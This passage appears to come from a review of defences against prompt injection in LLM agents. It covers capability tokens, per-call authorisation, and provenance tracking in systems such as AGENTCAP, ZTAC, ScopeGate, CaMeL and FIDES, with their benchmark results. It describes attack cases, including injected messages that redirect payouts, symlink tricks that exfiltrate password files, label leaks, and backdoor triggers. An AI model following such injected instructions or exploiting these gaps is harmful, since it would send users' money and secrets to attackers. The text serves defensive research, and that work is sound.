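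The tokens are hard to forge. Unlike a secret link, a copied token is useless to an outsider, because the gateway checks that the agent presenting it is the one it names. AGENTCAP also lets one agent delegate to another. If a token allows action *a* on resource *r*, with *b* calls remaining, expiry time *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the delegated token must satisfy *a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*. A supervising agent can thus give a worker fewer calls or less time, but it cannot narrow access from a folder to one file, which a wrapper in E can do in a few lines.

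Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks with injected instructions. An attack counts as successful here only if it achieved the attacker's goal, so attempts that AGENTCAP blocked don't count.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | Attacks that succeeded with AGENTCAP | Drop in tasks completed with no attack, in percentage points |
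|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 |

The checks themselves take less than 0.2 milliseconds. The attacks that still succeeded needed only to produce a misleading answer, exploited arguments that the policy didn't protect, or placed hostile values in fields that the researchers had forgotten to label. The gains are large, but each figure comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence. The researchers also wrote the policies after reading the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, which a company deploying an agent for unpredictable work could not do.

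AGENTCAP also keeps a trust score for each agent, which falls by 30% after every refused call. Starting from 0.8, three refusals in a row bring it to 0.274, and the system revokes all of the agent's permissions. This limits a persistent attacker, but a stranger who can't steal anything may still be able to halt Alice's work with three injected requests.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) uses "capability" for a record that names its holder and a resource and is marked "allow", "ask" or "deny". An object reference cannot deny anything, so these records are closer to entries in an access list. The paper does share the object-capability principle that showing a model a tool should not give it permission to use the tool. This matters for agents that write their own tools, because they can add as many as they like without gaining access to any existing file or account.

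### Names that lead to the wrong object

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) starts from a fault that references would avoid, in which a check approves a name and a later step connects that name to something else. For example, a coding agent asks to read config.txt, which sounds harmless, but the file is a link to .env, where the project keeps its passwords. Commey traces many published attacks on coding agents to faults of this kind.

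Commey's system, ZTAC, assumes a stronger attacker than PORTICO or AGENTCAP does. The attacker controls the model, the runtime and any code the agent runs, and may have planted files in the project beforehand. ZTAC therefore puts the whole agent in a sandbox whose only route to files, programs and the network is a separate program called the broker. The agent signs each request. The broker follows any links to find the actual file, applies its rules to that file, and confirms that the file it opens is the one it checked. If a rule requires human approval, the reviewer sees the actual file's name.

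An approval also has to refer to an object rather than a name, as Commey learned from an early version of ZTAC. An agent asked to read cert.txt, a link to a harmless test certificate, and the reviewer agreed. The agent then ran a script that pointed the link at .env and used the same approval to read the passwords in that file. Commey fixed this by attaching approvals to the file itself. The flaw was one of eight that Commey found in the system while building the tests, and seven of the eight were confusions between names and objects.

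Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, including re-creations of ten published incidents. An ordinary allowlist let 66 succeed, and one with a sandbox for commands let 56 through. ZTAC let two succeed, blocked 58, and held 14 for a reviewer. Both successful attacks disguised a stolen key and sent it to an address that the rules allowed. These results are impressive against a very powerful attacker. However, Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence and used one small Python project, and the search for new attacks kept revealing new gaps.

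The agent in ZTAC holds no references. It sends names, the signature identifies the agent, and a list of rules determines whether the request is allowed. The agent can access any path in the project that matches no rule. This is access control by identity with unusually careful name lookup. Inside the broker, however, Commey relies on something very like a capability. The broker opens the project folder, moves from there one directory at a time, and refuses to follow links.

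With a C-list, the runtime could do the careful lookup once for each file, when somebody grants access to it, and give the model a number that refers to the actual file. Pointing a link elsewhere afterwards would change nothing, because the number would still refer to the original file. Whoever grants access would still need to see what the name leads to.

### Shells and browsers

References protect Alice because each one allows only a few actions, but a shell allows nearly any action. If the shell runs with Alice's account, a single entry in the agent's table gives the agent access to every file she has, and the model picks those files by typing their names. This fully restores ambient authority. Developers can't leave the shell out, because a coding agent has to run tests and build programs. Inspecting each command doesn't solve the problem either. As Commey points out, an interpreter such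 as Python accepts a whole program as its argument, so no check on arguments can make it safe.

PORTICO tries to identify the files, network addresses and other resources a command will affect, then applies the contract to each. If it cannot classify a command, it refuses to run it or asks for approval. Santos-Grueiro claims protection only for calls that pass through this process, and tested the classification only on shell commands that came up in the experiments.

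ZTAC lets a program run any code but limits what that code can reach. The broker starts each program in a sandbox built from its file rules, and the program cannot use the network, read protected files or start another program. Even a hostile Python script can therefore access little more than the project. This corresponds to giving the shell its own short C-list, although the program still opens files by name within the project.

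The restrictions hinder ordinary development. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. The failures were a build that had to start a second program, the creation of a Python virtual environment, and a common form of the "git commit" command. Without the sandbox, the broker had to refuse all interpreters, and completed operations fell to 35. Speed is less of a concern. A request that does nothing takes 4 milliseconds, and the programs Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it.

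Even a well-confined shell can affect what happens outside it. Eight of Commey's attacks planted a file that the developer's editor or version-control program would later run with the developer's authority. All eight succeeded against the allowlist and the command sandbox. ZTAC held five for review and blocked three, because its rules list the kinds of file that such tools run. Commey concedes that no rule can determine whether a change is safe when the agent was supposed to edit a test or build script. The developer will eventually run the script, and only somebody who reads the change can judge it. In Miller's terms, an agent with permission only to edit a file has authority over whatever later runs that file.

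Endo's developers would go further and replace the shell with Hardened JavaScript, in which programs have no ambient authority. In *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, kriskowal proposes letting the model write such programs and turning each one into a request that the user sees before it runs. The agent would start with a store for pet names, a way to send messages, one worker process to run code in, and the ability to request and save further capabilities. It would have to request even its connection to the language model.

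This fits the programme better than PORTICO, AGENTCAP or ZTAC does, but the evidence for it is thin. The plan's sections on security considerations and tests are empty. A user would also have to understand the code in each request, and people who approve tool calls without reading them are unlikely to read programs. Compilers, test suites and version-control tools open files by name, so a coding agent would still need an ordinary shell to run them. With shell access, for example, a coding agent can use Endo's own debugging script to read other agents' inboxes and send messages as the host, however few references those other agents hold.

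Browsers raise the same problem. Alice's usual browser is logged in to her bank, her mail and her employer, and a web address is a name that anyone can write. A developer can start the agent in a fresh browser with no cookies and allow it to visit only one site. But if the task requires logging in to that site, the session normally lets the agent do anything Alice could do there. Narrowing that access would require support from the site itself or a wrapper around its programming interface, like the one that holds Alice's token in the invoice example. Santos-Grueiro lists browser tools among the things PORTICO's tests did not cover. ZTAC's broker can fetch pages from listed hosts and checks each redirect, but it does not give the agent a browser.

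Applying this view to a coding agent currently means choosing a folder, a few network addresses and the programs that may run, which is much coarser than granting access to three messages and an add-only folder. Finer control requires developers to rebuild tools around references. serefayar, who favours the approach, warns that it is hard to learn, its tools are immature, and a team has to commit to it from the start instead of adding it gradually to an existing system.

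## The view that every tool call needs its own check

Most agent developers already have tools that accept names, addresses and amounts as text. They could put an ordinary program between the model and the tools to inspect every call, instead of rebuilding the tools around references. Supporters of this approach, like supporters of object capabilities, assume that somebody will eventually deceive the model. But they would let the model write any payee or file name, and have the program refuse the call if a rule does not allow that value.

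In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic argues that every tool call needs its own check. Tool exposure, which the paper calls "capability gating", determines which tools are available to the model. Authorisation determines whether a particular call, with its specific values, may go ahead. A developer who makes "issue_refund" available has decided that the agent may issue refunds, but not to whom or for how much. Checking the format of the arguments doesn't settle this either, because an attacker's account number looks just like a merchant's. If the runtime executes any well-formed call, the model's output in effect determines who gets paid.

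### What three frameworks do by default

Developers often build a runtime from a framework, a library of ready-made code for running agents. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit used fixed versions so that others could repeat it. After the model writes a call, none of the three frameworks by default checks the actual argument values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

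| Framework | Default limits on the model | Treatment of argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool must be on the menu, and the arguments must usually have the right form | The framework passes them to the tool. Developers can add a step in which a person approves the call. |
| LlamaIndex | The tool must be on the menu | The framework passes them to the tool. A person approves the call only if the tool's author wrote such a step. |
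| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action must be on a permitted list and within the scope of the Stripe key | The toolkit forwards amounts, customers and redirect addresses as the model wrote them. |

Mellafe Zuvic does not report a security flaw in any of these products and tested no live service. The audit also did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may run its own checks. The gap becomes dangerous when a developer adds tools that can move money or change records and relies on the framework to check calls to them. Careful developers can write the check into each tool, and an audit of defaults cannot show how many do. Mellafe Zuvic also does not claim to have invented checks on individual calls, which earlier projects such as MiniScope had already proposed for agents.

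### The payout account

Suppose an online shop's payment assistant has a tool, "update_payout_account", that sets the bank account receiving the shop's takings. A message that appears to come from the finance department leads the model to write a call with the account "acct_ATTACKER_999". Mellafe Zuvic built this case in LangChain with a simulated shop, and the framework changed the account. The model's output was fixed in advance, so the demonstration shows only what happens after such a message has led a model to write the call.

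The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a short program that examines the same call in five steps:

1. Is the tool in the policy? ScopeGate refuses any tool that the policy does not list. This one is listed.
2. Are the argument values approved? The policy approves only "acct_MERCHANT_001" for this tool, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. Is the amount acceptable? For a payment or refund, it must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
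4. Is there protection against repeats? Where the policy requires it, the runtime must supply an idempotency key, an identifier by which a payment service can recognise a second copy of the same request.
5. Has the call passed everything? If not, or if the check itself hits an error, ScopeGate refuses.

The fourth step of the published algorithm checks that a key is present, but not whether an earlier call used it, so the tool or the payment service still has to catch repeated calls. Refusal by default covers tools more fully than arguments. If nobody has written a list of approved values for an argument, the second step ignores that argument and the model can give it any value.

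Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways around the check, including lookalike letters, invisible characters, misspelled tool names and odd amounts. The current version allowed none of them. In a second test, a language model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.

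The prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier version of the check, which refused any amount greater than the ceiling. Computers use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for the result of a meaningless calculation. Any comparison with NaN comes out false, so the check did not refuse it. The current version accepts an amount only if it is finite and within range, which excludes NaN. A check this short can still be wrong, but a programmer can find the fault and fix it permanently, which nobody can yet do with a model's susceptibility to persuasion.

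ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls, but that is too few to show that it rarely blocks them. If it wrongly refused one legitimate call in five, it would still allow ten in a row about one time in nine. The payout example suggests that the inconvenience would arise when a shop opens a new bank account. Somebody would first have to add the account to the approved list, which is most of the work the tool was meant to save.

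### Why the model may not write the rules

The hostile message can change the account in the model's call but not the approved list, which the shop's staff wrote and the model cannot alter. If the model could add accounts to the list, an attacker could use the message to make it add the new account and then make the call.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore forbids any part of the policy to come from model output, even indirectly. A developer may not let a model draft the approved list in advance or fill it in at the start of a conversation, and may not refresh the list from a web page that the agent can edit. The ban is this broad because ScopeGate is also meant to contain a model whose training somebody has tampered with so that a secret phrase triggers a theft. Such a model could put the thief's account on the list before any hostile message arrived.

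The drawback is that people must write every rule. They can do that for a payment assistant with a few tools and known payees, but they can hardly do it for a general assistant that gets a different request each time.

### Progent

*Progent* (2025) also checks each call's tool and arguments with ordinary code and refuses any call that no rule allows, but it takes the opposite position on who writes the rules. A language model writes them for each task, using only the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. A hostile email therefore cannot influence the initial rules, though a tampered model could.

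That policy may be too strict. If Alice asks her agent to send the minutes to whoever chaired the meeting, nobody knows the address until the agent has looked it up. Progent lets the model propose a new policy after a tool returns a result, but by then the model may have read hostile text. Progent therefore applies a new policy automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Otherwise it asks for approval. It makes this comparison with a solver, a program that uses logic to check all possible call arguments at once, so the result doesn't depend on a language model. An injected instruction can still make the policy needlessly strict and block Alice's task, but it cannot add a payee without approval.

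The researchers tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, another collection of simulated attacks. To imitate a careless user, they set Progent to approve every loosening of its policy automatically. The share of attacks that achieved their goal fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with no updates, cut the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of proposed updates were loosenings. When a person reviewed the first policy and each loosening, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to an unrestricted recipient.

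They also left out two attacks that try to steer the agent towards a particular legitimate hotel, because a false recommendation need not involve a forbidden call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, who built the rival system AGENTCAP, restored those attacks when they ran Progent's released code on AgentDojo. Progent's attack success rate was about the same as AGENTCAP's 5.09%. Without an attack, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks, compared with 78.35% for AGENTCAP and about 81% for the unprotected agent. Under attack, Progent completed 59.64% and AGENTCAP 74.88%. Progent's generated rules often allowed only the values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. These measurements come from a single run by a competitor, but the explanation is plausible for any system that must guess the right arguments in advance.

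*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee is only as good as its policies, and that hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen them. The solver now catches any such loosening and sends it for approval, so Progent's protection depends on how carefully someone reads the request.

### A refund that can go to only one customer

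Supporters of object capabilities can accept nearly all of the audit and still reject the paper's title. In Hardy's account, a capability "both identifies the file and authorizes" writing to it. A bare "issue_refund" tool authorizes refunds, but the model identifies the payee separately by writing an account number. The tool therefore resembles the home files license that Tymshare gave its compiler, and an object-capability programmer would expect it to fail the same way.

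Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft edited by Alan Karp, describe the general fault. If someone receives one permission that covers many things, each request has to name its target separately, and the confused deputy returns. Their remedy is to derive a narrower permission for the one target and use that in the request. For refunds, a runtime could do this with a wrapper:

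```
makeRefund(payments, order, ceiling):
    used = false
    return an object with
        refund(amount):
            if used:                            fail
            if amount is not a finite number
               above 0 and up to the ceiling:   fail
            used = true
            payments.send(order.customer, amount)
```

The runtime puts this object in the agent's table, and the model writes only the object's number and an amount. A hostile message can name any account, but the method takes no account argument, so the model cannot pass one to it. The design also covers the other checks, because a tool that isn't in the table cannot run, the object works only once, and the ceiling is built into it. Miller and Shapiro treat such restricting objects as a normal product of capability programming, rather than a separate access-control system added afterwards.

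However, this design removes only the choice of payee. The amount still needs the same check that ScopeGate makes, and a programmer who wrote it carelessly would let NaN through here as well. Creating the object also requires a check. If a support agent serves thousands of customers, some code has to turn an order number into a refund object and check that the order belongs to the customer who is asking. The reference then prevents anything the model reads later from redirecting the refund.

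A central policy can come close to this if it is equally specific. Suppose a platform pays many merchants and keeps all their accounts on one approved list. A dishonest merchant could plant a message that redirects a competitor's takings to the dishonest merchant's own account, and ScopeGate would allow the payment because that account is on the list. Access lists would have left Tymshare's statistics file exposed in the same way. ScopeGate's published algorithm attaches approved values to a tool, not to the merchant being served, so the platform would have to load a separate policy for each merchant. With one payee in each policy, ScopeGate would block payments to the wrong payee as reliably as the refund object does, but it could still allow a second refund that the object would refuse.

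### Rules in one place or authority that travels

The remaining dispute is over where to keep the permission. Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, argues for storing the rules in a gateway that every call must pass through. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a gateway. The sample rule allows the refund tool if the caller is labelled "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500. Anyone who reads the rule can tell that no prompt injection will produce a refund of 600. An administrator can lower the limit to 200 by editing one line, and the new limit applies to every agent at the next call. With refund objects, each object already handed out keeps the old limit unless its programmer made it look up the current one.

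Keeping the rules in one place also lets a developer look for dangerous combinations of permissions before any agent runs. AGENTCAP issues permissions as signed tokens, but a central policy determines which permissions it issues, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a program to analyse that policy. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, the program checked all 28 pairs and confirmed that the agent could never hold access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time. It also found that nobody could use the permission to delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other. To do the same analysis for references, a developer would have to examine the code of every wrapper.

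But a rule that is easy to read may allow more than its author wanted. Brooker's rule doesn't restrict who receives refunds or how many are issued, so a deceived agent could send ten refunds of 499 to a thief. Brooker also describes, in words, a stricter policy that allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. To enforce it, the gateway would need access to records of orders and past refunds. Each such addition makes the rules harder to understand, as Hardy found with Tymshare's rule for opening files.

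Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) present the capability side's current objection in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation working-group report to which Karp contributed. They argue that systems such as Cedar, the language of Brooker's rule, still decide by the caller's identity and so remain open to confused deputies, and they point out that every request has to wait for the policy to be evaluated. The identity objection fits Brooker's sample rule well. It fits ScopeGate less well because ScopeGate never checks the caller's identity, though its shared lists can fail in much the same way. The delay matters little where the check is a few comparisons on the same machine.

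Their case is stronger when agents pass work to each other. IETF's *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), a proposed internet standard, would let a planning agent receive a signed token, narrow its permissions, and pass the narrower token to an agent that calls tools. The recipient could narrow the permissions again but never widen them. Zagidulin and Caballero note that the holder of such a certificate can do this without contacting any server, whereas with Cedar an administrator has to change the central store. Two agents that belong to different companies may have no administrator whom both accept. A company whose agents all use its own gateway has less to gain from tokens that agents can pass to each other.

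Authority carried in a token or reference still needs a shared record for some purposes. Every system in Zagidulin and Caballero's comparison must contact some online party to learn that a permission has been revoked. Spending limits also need a shared record. If a company lets ten agents spend a combined 2,000 a day, and each holds a copy of a token with that limit, they could spend 20,000. Schrock (2026) points out in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token alone cannot enforce a shared budget or show whether a payment went through when the reply was lost. Somebody has to keep a running total and reserve the money before each payment. A reference can lead to the object that keeps the total, but all ten agents must then go through that object, much as they would go through Brooker's gateway.

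## The view that the origin of every value must be tracked

An approved list of accounts is little help to a general assistant, which often has to take an address or account number from a message. In those cases, a legitimate value differs from a malicious one in who supplied it. Some researchers would therefore have the runtime record each value's provenance, meaning which sources have influenced it, and check that record before every tool call. AGENTCAP does a little of this when it checks that a payment's recipient appears in a trusted source.

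### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an early design that uses two language models. The privileged model receives Alice's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes values between them.

Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and displays it to Alice when the privileged model issues a display command. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot start a tool call, because only the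 privileged model can call tools and it never receives the email's text. The controller may pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only after checking that the output belongs to a fixed set, such as a list of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets outside text through undoes the protection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, describes another flaw. The quarantined model often supplies the arguments of a tool call. If it takes an email address from a hostile document, the privileged model will send Alice's file to that address without seeing the address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked example in which an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the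 plan then sends.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the two models and adds labels. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, before anyone fetches outside data.
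2. An interpreter built for the purpose runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. Where the program needs information from outside text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call. Some policies ask the user to decide.

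*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule for combining such labels. If *x* and *y* have sources *S*(*x*) and *S*(*y*) and permitted readers *R*(*x*) and *R*(*y*), anything computed from both has sources *S*(*x*) ∪ *S*(*y*) and permitted readers *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*). For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

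Suppose Alice writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for. His message in the shared folder gives its name and his address." Someone else with access to the folder has altered the message. The privileged model might write this program, in which `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

```
message  = read_file("Message from Bob")
name     = ask_reader("Which document does Bob want?", message)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
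document = find_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Bob wanted the 2027 budget, which only he and Alice may read. The policy for `send_email` requires that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment.

| Change to Bob's message | What happens | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker adds an order to delete the folder | The program has no line that deletes anything | The fixed program |
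| The attacker replaces Bob's address with another | The program tries to send the budget to the attacker, who is not a permitted reader | The policy on labels |
| The attacker changes "2027 budget" to "2026 budget", which Bob may also read | Bob receives the wrong document | Nothing |

A stricter policy that required the document's name to come from a trusted source would block the request even when nobody had altered anything, because Alice told the agent to take the name from the message. So would a policy that accepted only addresses from trusted sources. CaMeL could then ask Alice to approve the address, but this would help only if she knows what Bob's address should be.

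Because the whole program is written before it runs, other software can check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker for CaMeL that does this. In one example, a security team's rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. The checker examines every path through the program, and if one breaks the rule, it sends that path back to the privileged model for repair. This avoids running a program that would fail at its last step. The interpreter still has to check anything that depends on the actual values.

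### Labels that share a name with references

CaMeL is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but its capabilities are the labels, which are not capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. A label doesn't give anyone the power to act, though the interpreter can use it as grounds to refuse a call. Alice's program can call `send_email` with any address as text, and the call uses whatever credentials the tool has. A list of permitted readers is closer to an access-control list that travels with the data.

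CaMeL shares some features with object-capability systems. The interpreter keeps the labels outside the text, so an attacker cannot forge one by writing it in an email. The privileged model uses variables whose contents it cannot see, much as a process refers to capabilities by their positions in a C-list. The labels also record who chose the target of a request, information that Close said access lists lose.

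*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that combines tracking with real references. The agent writes programs in a safe subset of Scala 3, where it can reach a folder or a network host only through a reference. The compiler works out which references each piece of code can use. Secret text arrives in a wrapper, and a program may apply a function to the wrapped text only if that function holds no references. The agent can therefore have a trusted model summarise a secret contract, but any code that would send the summary elsewhere fails to compile. TACIT blocked all but one of the injections in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which most of these systems report results.

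### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising messages. Each attack places an injection in data that the agent will read. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The standard set has 629 pairs of tasks and attacks. In the AGENTCAP tests, an unprotected GPT-4o agent completed about four-fifths of the tasks when not under attack, and nearly half the attacks succeeded.

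Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest. Later tests by other teams confirmed the security but found a much larger drop. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, which may account for some of the gap.

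In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with its policies on and off, and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI. They ran each task three times. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so CaMeL's totals are smaller.

| System | Tasks completed without attack, GPT-5.2 | Same, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Same, MiMo-v2.5 |
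|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

The fixed program stopped most of the attacks. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 banking pairings need a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but they also prevented the agent from completing nearly half the tasks it had completed without them. AgentDojo's banking tasks are therefore a weak test of labels, since an agent without labels would have scored almost as well.

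The fixed program failed in one case, when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and ran the matching tool, so the file determined the agent's actions. With the policies off, an attack succeeded this way once with each model.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an agent without a defence.

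### Mistakes in the tracking

The policies are only as good as the labels, and Garby and colleagues found faults in CaMeL's. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, for example, CaMeL treated the result as trusted. An honest program could easily do that. They also showed that a secret can escape through a line that never runs:

```
low  = true
rich = true
if balance > limit:   low = false
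if low:               rich = false
if rich:              send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the limit, the interpreter sets `low` to false and labels it secret. It then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and isn't labeled secret, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the limit, no email goes out. Either way, the stranger learns something about the balance. This fault is less urgent than the one with inserted text, because an attacker who can only write emails can't write CaMeL's program.

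RANDORI runs on a small language that Garby and colleagues designed to prevent such leaks. They proved its interpreter correct in Lean, a proof checker. The privileged model first tests its program on invented data until it works, so error messages caused by real, possibly hostile data cannot influence the program. When it writes the program, the model may also mark particular untrusted values as acceptable, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Endorsement lets RANDORI complete tasks that CaMeL's policies block, but it also let the two successful attacks through. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocks this attack but completes fewer tasks (with MiMo-v2.5, for example, 26 of 48 instead of 31).

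### FIDES

The paper by Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, introduces a more flexible system, FIDES. The model chooses each tool call after seeing the results of earlier ones, as in an ordinary agent, so there is no fixed program. However, the runtime replaces untrusted parts of those results with variables. In a list of emails, for instance, the model might see the dates but variable names in place of the subjects and bodies. It can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or ask a quarantined model about them.

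The model can also open a variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policies refuse consequential actions from that point on. A separate policy prevents data from going to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. A policy can relax the first rule by accepting answers of a very limited form. Suppose Alice wants a calendar entry if any of her three latest emails proposes a meeting. The quarantined model answers only yes or no, so a hostile email can influence the agent's decision by only one bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading it. The version that Costa and colleagues tested left out these restricted answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

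| GPT-4o agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policies, but nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, policies on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The percentages are for tasks without an attack. The attack counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The researchers also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the zeros show that the policies work when the labels are right, but the test did not measure whether developers would label the fields correctly. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

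### Flexibility and guarantees

CaMeL and FIDES both limit what an agent can do after it has read outside text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that some such limit is unavoidable. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and suggest building agents for narrower purposes. Debenedetti is one of the paper's authors. It describes six designs:

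| Design | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from a fixed list of actions and never read the results | A support bot that links to the customer's last order or the password settings | Results cannot influence the bot |
| Fix the list of tool calls first | Read today's calendar, then email it to John Doe | Change the text of the email |
| Give each document to a separate model that returns a restricted answer | Ask of each file whether it is an invoice | Get a false file counted as an invoice |
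| Two models with variables | Find an address in a text and send mail to it | Change the address |
| Write a program first | Read the calendar, have a model format it, then send it | Change the text of the email |
| Delete the user's request before writing the reply | Turn a customer's question into a database search, then answer from the results | Influence the search, but not the wording of the reply |

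The support bot is the safest of these but the least useful. It cannot tell a customer what their last order contained, because it never receives the order's contents. A program can do far more, but hostile text can then alter the data it handles, so CaMeL adds labels to the data.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

If Alice says "John has emailed me about the project files, please follow his instructions", nobody can write a useful program before reading the email. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on the data. It did for 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of workspace tasks. The newer AgentDyn benchmark concentrates on tasks that require replanning. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on these tasks, and it completed none of them.

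Their own system, ROPE, lets the agent choose its actions freely but restricts where important values may come from. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads Alice's request and sets a rule for each sensitive argument, such as a payee or a web address. The rule might accept only values in the request, or also values from a sender she named or from her own records, such as past orders. As the agent works, ordinary code marks which texts came from those sources, using evidence such as a verified sender address. It then allows a call only if each value under such a rule appears whole in an accepted text, so "evil.com" doesn't count as appearing in "notevil.com".

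In one test task, the user told the agent that Lily had emailed a link to a document, and asked it to download the document, summarise it and email her the summary. A system that had to plan from the request alone guessed Lily's address and sent the summary there. Another hid the addresses from the agent, which then emailed the summary to the user. ROPE accepted the link and the address because the request named Lily as a source.

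ROPE gave the best combination of safety and usefulness in these tests. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, the unprotected agent completed 46.7% of tasks, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, it completed only 6.7% of tasks. Ma and colleagues also used *AutoDojo* (2026), a program that rewrites each injection to get past the defence. It made almost no difference to ROPE, but with one model it raised the attack success rate against DRIFT, which judges the agent's behaviour against a plan, from 7.1% to 28.5%. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, wrote ROPE's rules, and the benchmark has only 60 user tasks.

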